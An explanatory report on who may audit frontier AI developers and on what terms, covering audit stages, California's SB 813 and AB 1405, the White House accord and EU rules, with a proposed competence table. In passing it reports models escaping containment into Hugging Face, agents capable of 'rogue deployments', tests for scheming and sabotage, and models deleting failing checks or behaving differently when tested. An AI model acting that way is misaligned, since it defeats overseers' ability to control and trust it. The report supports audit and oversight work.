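# Qualification and independence criteria for external AI safety auditors

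## What an external AI safety auditor does

An external AI safety auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that checks the developer's systems, safeguards or claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The developer being audited is called the auditee. Most auditees discussed here are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). Much of what outsiders would want to know about these companies is confidential, and some of it should stay that way, so the auditor examines the confidential material and tells everyone else how far to trust the company's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the work as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against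 relevant standards. It also requires the auditor to have deep, secure access to non-public information, a condition that many existing arrangements don't meet.

External AI safety auditing drew little attention until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, and a voluntary White House accord encouraged outside checks more generally. CNBC (2026) reported the following month that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

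### Who checks, and what they check

In a first-party check, the developer examines its own work. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, an in-house rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and its *strengthening safety with external testing* presents outside testing as a supplement. A second-party check comes from someone with a commercial stake in the answer, usually a customer, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. A third-party check comes from someone who neither built the system nor intends to buy it. These labels describe the checker's relationship to the system and indicate little about the quality of the check. The developer's own staff may run the best-informed test, but outsiders still have reason to discount it.

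An outside assessor is not necessarily an auditor. In November 2026, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, whom it will help to debug training runs, though it will also publish findings. This work sounds closer to consulting than to auditing.

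Testing a model is narrower than auditing a company. An evaluator typically gives an AI system questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, for instance, lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal it picks up from its instructions or surroundings. A company audit may use such results, but it also examines who can approve a release, how well the company protects its models from theft, and what its staff let AI agents do before any product ships.

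*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust. That conclusion depends on the companies' monitoring and security as much as on the models. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component in isolation and treating the result as a verdict on the whole organisation.

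Even a good model test can fail to cover the version the developer releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 but could not properly test the effectiveness of the final configuration.

The word "audited" is imprecise on its own, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

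### One audit, from scope to report

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a single assessment in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December 2026, staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, are to work at OpenAI and review its internal alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They will assess how well these tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. The terms cover some stages of an audit better than others, so this section also draws on other recent cases.

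An audit begins with scoping, when the auditor and the company agree which claims the auditor will examine, against what criteria and for how long. The auditor needs to know the risk well enough to turn a general worry into claims that can be checked. For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research turned the worry that models might covertly work against their developers into four claims, one of which is that training did not reward such behaviour. The company can influence the result at this stage, before the examination starts. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower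 than METR had proposed.

The scope of an audit also includes how much time the auditor gets. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to the disclosure standard it follows, 20 or more are often necessary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports this case and quotes a researcher who says evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

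Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role. He argues that auditors cannot examine a role that none of them understands. Few small organisations can cover every role alone, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontractors and consortia. One lead auditor then has to answer for the whole audit, and needs the skill to choose and supervise the others. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who comes on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company can also use a veto to keep out an awkward critic, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason was behind a refusal.

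Auditors need access, and enough engineering knowledge to ask for the right material and handle it securely. Transluce is to receive a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). It will also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from past runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, unless there are people to ask.

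Testing and analysis require experimental design, statistics, machine-learning engineering and knowledge of the particular hazard, such as hacking or virology. Transluce researchers found in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor who tests from inside a lab has to account for this difference.

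A second difficulty is the volume of material to read. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face incident with six days on site. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. The company influences this stage of the audit through what it supplies. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI provides the devices, the computing power and the selection of internal tests, though Transluce may also run some of its own tools and evaluations.

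Interviewing staff takes different skills, closer to an accident investigator's than a programmer's. Staff can point to things the auditor did not know to look for. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying that it also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

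Last, the auditors judge how much their tests can support and write a report that states the limits plainly. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models. This is a large gap, because access to such models is one of the main advantages an embedded team has over an ordinary outside tester. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not resolved. Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

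An audit report also goes out of date, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

### Four kinds of official approval

Rules about auditors use four terms that people often confuse. Registration means entry on a public list, usually with duties attached but little or no test of skill. A café owner, for example, can join the local council's list of food premises without a test of their cooking. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a person, product or management system meets a standard, like the organic label on a carton of milk. Accreditation applies to the body that does the checking. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, accredits the organisations that inspect organic farms as competent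 to do those inspections. Licensing is a legal rule that only approved people or organisations may do the work, as with taxi drivers in most cities.

An AI auditor might issue a certification to a developer while holding an accreditation itself. Job titles don't reliably show which system applies. For example, an American "certified public accountant" holds a state licence.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

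The usual way of thinking about independence comes from financial auditing. It divides independence into two parts, and an auditor can have one without the other. Independence in fact means that nothing is influencing the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that the auditor has no ties that would make an informed outsider doubt that judgement.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, is placing evaluators at Anthropic while also promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses. This may not influence the evaluators at all, but outsiders cannot tell, and NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the conflict. An auditor who starts with no ties to declare can also come to find criticism hard to write after months of working among friendly colleagues. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".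 Rule-makers cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind, so most independence rules govern ties that people can list and check.

### Who does the work in late 2026

Andrew Freedman estimated to NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes government-approved verification bodies for AI. The best-known evaluators are small, and CNBC describes them as mostly non-profits. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it, and it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its funding has grown much faster. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though commitments are promises and may cover several years. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according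 to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Vals AI is a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for particular industries. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The leading AI developers are far larger, with thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars raised. Large professional firms also do this work, though so far this mainly means Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, supplies the evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic pays for that work directly, although it says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Government institutes also test models, and academics can do so too.

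Many people in this field gained their expertise at the companies they now examine. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, and in January 2026 he launched AVERI, a frontier AI auditing institute, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. Developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a former employee may keep a financial interest in the company. Auditors who never worked at a developer still depend on one for access. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with them. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at those companies.

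Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluation groups should be called "independent", because they have board members and funders in common and former OpenAI staff among them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, thinks much the same ties come with competence, since people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers at some point in their careers. If he is right, a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people able to do the work.

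## What current laws and commitments require of auditors

Several current laws and commitments either require developers to have audits or set criteria for who can conduct them, but not both. California regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire one. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an auditor, but the published milestones do not describe who would qualify. The European Union comes closest to doing both, although its most detailed rules cover a different kind of AI product from the models frontier developers train.

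### SB 813: verifiers approved by California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if it has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing methods to assess them.

The law binds the agency, which has to set up the scheme, and the auditors that choose to apply, but not developers. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

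Developers don't get much legal benefit from volunteering, either. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and perhaps a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Without that presumption, demand for IVOs will depend on reputation, customers or a later law.

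Almost any kind of organization may apply, including a company, a non-profit or a university. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and enough documentation for the agency to check its claims.

To assess competence, the agency must consider whether the applicant employs or otherwise engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". The words "otherwise engages" allow for subcontractors. The law doesn't define "sufficient", so the agency will have to do so with help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know what a good test looks like, but their employers are potential auditees and will therefore have a say in who is qualified to audit them. The agency must also align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard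 for bodies that certify AI management systems, is one candidate.

On independence, the agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control. The applicant must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The company may pay it at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable finding. Unlike New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software and the EU's Digital Services Act, SB 813 doesn't list forbidden relationships. It also has no cooling-off period and no cap on the share of income an IVO can earn from one developer. An IVO that earned nearly all its income from one developer would only have to persuade the agency that it was managing the conflict.

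The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation that take account of conflicts of interest, misstatements in applications or audit reports, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The first report is due no sooner than a year after designation. An IVO can redact sensitive material, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

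SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to produce the application process and criteria. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, brings that deadline forward to 1 May 2027, by which time the agency must have posted the rules for applicants. Neither the law nor the order sets a date for the first designation.

### AB 1405: a register with legal force

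The second law, AB 1405 (chapter 178 of 2026), applies to auditors whether or not they want state-approved status. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the enacted text and summaries of earlier versions, which used the word "enrollment" and had some stricter rules. Older commentary is therefore unreliable on what the law requires.

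A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. This definition excludes much safety testing. For example, a university laboratory probably doesn't need to register if a developer asks it to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, and compliance with state law doesn't depend on the result. An audit of whether a frontier developer follows its own published safety framework is more likely to count, because an earlier California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to comply with their frameworks.

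Any person, partnership or corporation may register. The applicant supplies its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications or accreditations it holds and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It must also provide a standard operating procedure that refers to the audit standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. This procedure could be the most useful part of the register because customers and rivals could use it to compare methods, although auditors may redact trade secrets.

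AB 1405 bars unregistered people from doing covered audits, as a licensing law would, but its entry requirements are those of a registration, and the agency does not test applicants. The agency must also display a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Some customers will probably still read a state registration number as a mark of quality, particularly because auditors must print it on all advertising for covered audits.

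The law's competence rule applies after an auditor registers. The auditor must ensure that the people it assigns to each audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for it, including any specialist expertise. Assessing the team as a whole suits work that spans so many specialisms. However, the auditor assesses its own team, and the agency would normally learn of a mistake only if someone complained. The agency can adopt further professional standards on competence and independence, so it could make the rule more demanding without a new law.

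AB 1405 is more specific than SB 813 about ties:

- An auditor cannot take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- It cannot audit its own work, such as a monitoring system that it designed for the auditee.
- It cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.
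- Individuals cannot seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the auditee while they are taking part in the audit.

An engineer who leaves a developer's security team in March could not join an audit of that team's work until the following March. She could immediately join an audit of a department where she had played no material role, as long as the general rule on conflicts did not exclude her. An earlier, broader version of the bill barred auditors from auditing any developer that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

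Legislators also dropped a 12-month ban on accepting a job with the auditee after the audit. Under the enacted text, an auditor could start negotiating for such a job as soon as the audit ends. The hope of an offer could influence the report without the auditor breaking any rule.

Licensed accountants must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and competence rules for attestation and assurance work if they follow their own profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. That code has its own competence and independence requirements, and accountants have far more practice than AI researchers at managing conflicts of interest. But an accountancy licence is weak evidence that the holder can test a model for sabotage. The exemption also covers any additional standards the agency adopts under the same provision,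 so a tougher competence rule for AI auditors might not apply to accounting firms.

The auditor gives its report to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

Enforcement starts with complaints. The agency must set up an online channel for reports of misconduct, and it may investigate them. The law protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, though the auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own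 procedures. The agency does no routine inspections, so it might never learn of an incompetent audit that satisfied both the auditor and its client.

The executive order moves the register's opening from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. It does not mention the ban on unregistered audits, which still begins on 1 January 2029. The register should therefore be open for 13 months while unregistered auditors can lawfully conduct audits.

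The two laws do not fully align. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of auditor that conducts covered audits, but it also lets an IVO register with the agency without auditing compliance with state law. This probably means that an organisation could specialise in assessing risk and still be designated an IVO. If it also audited compliance, it would need to be on the AB 1405 register from 2029.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first step toward a system where more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement.

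### What California's expert group recommended

Newsom's executive order also asked the Government Operations Agency to advise on a much stricter system. It asked whether large frontier developers should have to host IVOs on site for periodic audits, and whether an independent party should verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file, using standards that an IVO had judged adequate.

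The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November 2026. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), one of its aims is to ensure that auditors produce accurate risk assessments rather than just regulatory theatre.

Under the report's plan, the state would set baseline requirements for developers, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This differs from the executive order, under which the verifiers would have judged which standards were adequate. Verifiers would turn the state's standards into testing procedures,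 according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency story. They would also have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that verifiers would need a licence, which California could revoke if they lacked sufficient independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. SB 813, by comparison, lets unapproved auditors keep working and developers ignore approved ones.

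The outcome on embedded evaluators is less clear. The governor's announcement describes verification at every stage, and UA.News describes ongoing assessments, but neither they nor CalMatters mention a recommendation to place verifiers inside the companies. A verifier could carry out continuous assessments at the developer's office or over a secure connection from its own, and the choice affects what it sees and how close it gets to the developer's staff.

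The report covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines by thresholds such as a single event that kills more than 50 people. It argues that a system of credentialed auditors for these risks would later make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. The administrative system may carry over, but the expertise would transfer less easily, because a team that can assess cyberattack capabilities may know very little about discrimination or children's mental health.

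None of these recommendations is law. State legislators could propose bills starting on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention auditors in the remarks CalMatters quoted.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, whereas California's enacted laws let companies decide whether to be audited.

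People who favour outside audits disagree about the effects of making them mandatory. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind AB 1405, worries that companies will test their models for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a legal requirement, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Both effects seem plausible. A company that volunteers for an audit may be more open with the auditor, but the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to volunteer. Mandatory audits also make the criteria for auditors more important, because a company that has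 to buy an audit it doesn't want has a strong incentive to choose an undemanding auditor.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act doesn't require audits, so it sets no criteria for auditors. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The enacted law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies instead on safety frameworks that developers publish and incident reports that they send to the state.

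### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December administration officials met the companies to set dates for some of its terms. According to a summary of the White House's statement carried by CNA (2026), the companies have until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team, engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety", and announce a process for internal controls, including some that stop models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

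These milestones set no qualifications for the auditor, such as experience with AI, accreditation or freedom from other business with the company. A signatory could presumably meet the deadline by hiring an evaluation non-profit, an accounting firm or a consultancy that already sells the signatory's products. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's existing outside assessors would count, because the phrase "monitor model safety" suggests continuing work and their pilots are short and narrow.

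The order of the deadlines also creates a practical problem. An auditor needs criteria to check a company against, but the companies can hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor that starts in December could help improve the standards, but if it helped write them, it would later be checking its own work, which AB 1405 forbids for covered audits in California.

The milestones give no one the job of checking the auditor. The board committee reviews the company's compliance, and it belongs to the company.

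### The European Union

The EU has two easily confused sets of criteria, one for outside evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models and one for the bodies that approve certain high-risk AI products before they go on sale.

The first set of requirements is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the European Commission in 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

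Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own testing. To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk being examined, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect confidential commercial information. For biological risks, neither a virologist who has never tested a language model nor a machine-learning engineer with no knowledge of biology would qualify alone, but they could as a team.

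These conditions deal with skill, security and confidentiality. None of them limits who pays the evaluator or where its staff used to work, so any such limit would have to come from the word "independent". The Code's requirement also applies only to tests of the model, not to audits of the company.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it fails to find anyone suitable, but it must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

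The second exception is realistic in a field of a few dozen organisations, where a strict rule could block a release because every competent evaluator was busy. But the developer runs the search and decides who is good enough, so it could set a demanding standard, reject every applicant and proceed without an external evaluator. The main safeguard is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It doesn't approve evaluators in advance, but it can question the developer's account, and the Commission's enforcement powers in this area began in August 2026.

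The Code also gives examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams in general, including a relevant PhD or equivalent research or engineering experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of applied work in a field directly relevant to the risk. It calls these qualifications indicative, so an applicant with two years' experience could still qualify in another way. The Code also accepts experience from a neighbouring field where the relevant one is very new.

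The second set of EU criteria is in Article 31 of the AI Act, which governs notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to check high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems and some AI in medical devices. Notified bodies don't certify frontier models themselves, so Article 31 doesn't currently apply directly to an audit of, say, OpenAI. However, it contains the fullest set of organisational requirements in any of these instruments.

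A notified body must be a legal entity established in a member state. It must have "the requisite competence in the specific field" and permanent access to enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff who know the relevant kinds of AI system. If it uses subcontractors, it must have enough expertise of its own to judge their work. It must also have suitable cybersecurity, procedures to protect confidential information and, in most cases, liability insurance.

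Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors cannot be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also cannot do other work that might compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. Accenture, with its commercial ties to Anthropic, would struggle to meet a rule like this if one applied to frontier models. The article is less strict about past employment, since it sets no fixed cooling-off period for former employees of AI companies.

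A public authority in each member state assesses the applicants, designates those that pass and monitors them. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. These provisions have applied since 2 August 2025. Notified bodies will check compliance with the duties on high-risk systems, which apply later.

### Years of experience, and a comparison

The two California laws, the White House milestones, the EU Code and Article 31 set no minimum number of years or minimum age for auditors. The EU Code comes closest by mentioning three years, but only as one example among several. California's agency could still set a threshold in its criteria for IVOs, which are due by May 2027.

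The comparison below covers the Californian, White House and European terms. "Silent" means that the instrument has no rule on the point or, for the accord, that the published milestones have none.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | White House accord (December milestones) | EU Code of Practice | AI Act, Article 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The state agency and auditors that apply | Anyone who audits compliance with California law on AI | Six companies, voluntarily | Developers that sign | Bodies that assess high-risk AI systems |
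| Must the developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, as a voluntary commitment | Outside model tests, with two exceptions | Only for some high-risk systems, under other articles |
| Who may audit | Any auditor; designation is optional | Registered auditors only | Silent | Evaluators that the developer finds qualified | Bodies that a member state has designated |
| Competence | "Sufficient technical expertise", which the agency has yet to define | The team must collectively have the skills for the audit | Silent | Expertise in the risk, plus skill and experience in model evaluation | Competence in the field and permanent access to qualified staff |
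| Independence | No control by the auditee; no payment that depends on results | No impairing interests or self-review; 12-month gap after relevant work for the auditee | Silent | Must be "independent"; the qualifying conditions do not cover pay or past jobs | No economic ties to the system; no conflicting consultancy |
| Cooling-off period after the audit | Silent | Silent; legislators dropped a 12-month ban | Silent | Silent | Silent |
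| Who checks the auditor | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, after complaints; the Board of Accountancy for accountants | Silent | The developer, under AI Office supervision | A national authority |
| Minimum years or age | Silent | Silent | Silent | Three years, as an example only; silent on age | Silent |
| Key dates | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Register due by 1 December 2027; ban on unregistered audits from 1 January 2029 | Auditor by 31 December 2026; internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Applied since 2 August 2025 |

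## Specifying and testing the competence an audit needs

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to decide what "sufficient technical expertise" means, and anyone who writes a similar requirement into a rule will also have to define it. The expertise needed depends on the audit. A team that can measure how well a model hacks may not know how to find out whether bad test results reach the company's board. A single definition of an expert AI auditor would therefore be too vague to apply or wrong for much of the work. It is easier to start with the claims the auditor will examine and then identify the skills needed to examine them.

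### From scope to skills

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop a model from giving useful help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. The auditor works out what evidence would show the claim to be false, which tasks would produce that evidence, and who can do each task:

- A capability tester measures what the model can do with its safeguards switched off.
- Someone skilled at misusing models tries to get past the safeguards.
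- A biologist judges whether the answers would help in a real laboratory, since a fluent answer may leave out the step that makes the work difficult.
- Someone with security and investigative skills checks that the tested version is the released one, and finds out who in the company can turn the safeguards off.
- The lead auditor decides whether the evidence, taken together, supports the claim.

A smaller team can check a narrower claim. If the developer claimed only that the model refuses a published list of dangerous questions, one capability tester could check it, but the public would learn much less. An auditor that has no biologist therefore has a reason to propose the narrower claim. To prevent this, a rule should set the audit's scope before anyone proposes a team.

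Psychologists who study hiring call this kind of exercise a job analysis. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) conclude that analysing the job carefully and then testing people on samples of it works better, on average, than testing for general traits that seem relevant.

### What good evaluation practice consists of

Capability testing has the clearest official description of any audit function. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers tests that software grades, often with a second AI model as the judge.

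The evaluator first defines exactly what the test should measure and checks that the questions measure it. The evaluator then adjusts the prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, a step called elicitation. An evaluator who skips elicitation may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it failed only because the prompt was bad.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions during elicitation can end up with a score that holds only for those questions. The network recommends three separate sets of questions: a handful for exploring, roughly 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% kept unseen until the final run. The network calls failure to separate them "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

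Evaluators should run each question several times, report the uncertainty, and compare a sample of the AI judge's grades with human ones. They should keep complete logs and record the model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. They should also read the transcripts, because a model can score well by finding the answers online or deleting the checks it fails. It may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.

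This guidance would be a good minimum standard for capability testers, but it leaves out much of what a frontier audit is for. The network excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It also excludes the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. An applicant could follow every recommendation and still be unable to assess whether a model deceives its developers.

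### A competence table

None of the laws and commitments described earlier lists skills by function. The table below is one possible starting point, based on the tasks in recent audits and, for capability testing, on the network's guidance.

| Audit function | Knowledge needed | Evidence that would show it | Who must have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Choosing valid tests, eliciting performance, statistics, reading logs | Code, settings and full logs from a past evaluation; a written critique of a flawed one | A specialist; the lead must be able to challenge the results |
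| Alignment testing | How training shapes behaviour; telling inability from unwillingness; signs that a model has recognised a test | A past study with its transcripts and rival explanations; success at finding a behaviour that someone has trained into a model | A specialist; the lead must know what the tests can support |
| Information security | Protection of models and internal systems, insider threats, tampering with training data | Redacted reports of past security tests; a practical exercise on a simulated network | A specialist; the lead must see all the findings |
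| Biological and chemical risk | Laboratory practice in the relevant field; safe handling of hazardous information | Relevant laboratory work; a scored review of model answers with planted errors | A specialist, when the scope includes these hazards |
| Governance review | How companies approve releases; interviewing; tracing a decision through records | Past investigation reports; a mock interview and a document exercise | The lead, or a specialist whom the lead supervises |
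| Audit method | Scoping, setting criteria, weighing evidence, managing conflicts, writing conclusions | Past audit reports; an audit credential; a conclusion drafted from a mixed file of evidence | Always the lead |

A rule-maker would need to adjust the table to fit each audit. A short test of one chatbot might need two of the rows, while an audit of a whole frontier developer would normally need all six.

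### Why the requirement should fall on the team

Few people could meet every row. If one practitioner in five were strong at any given function, and strength in one were unrelated to strength in another, about one in 15,600 would be strong at all six. Skills cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but a field of a few dozen organisations cannot staff its audits with such people. If the rule applied to each individual, the agency would have to set very low standards or disqualify nearly everyone.

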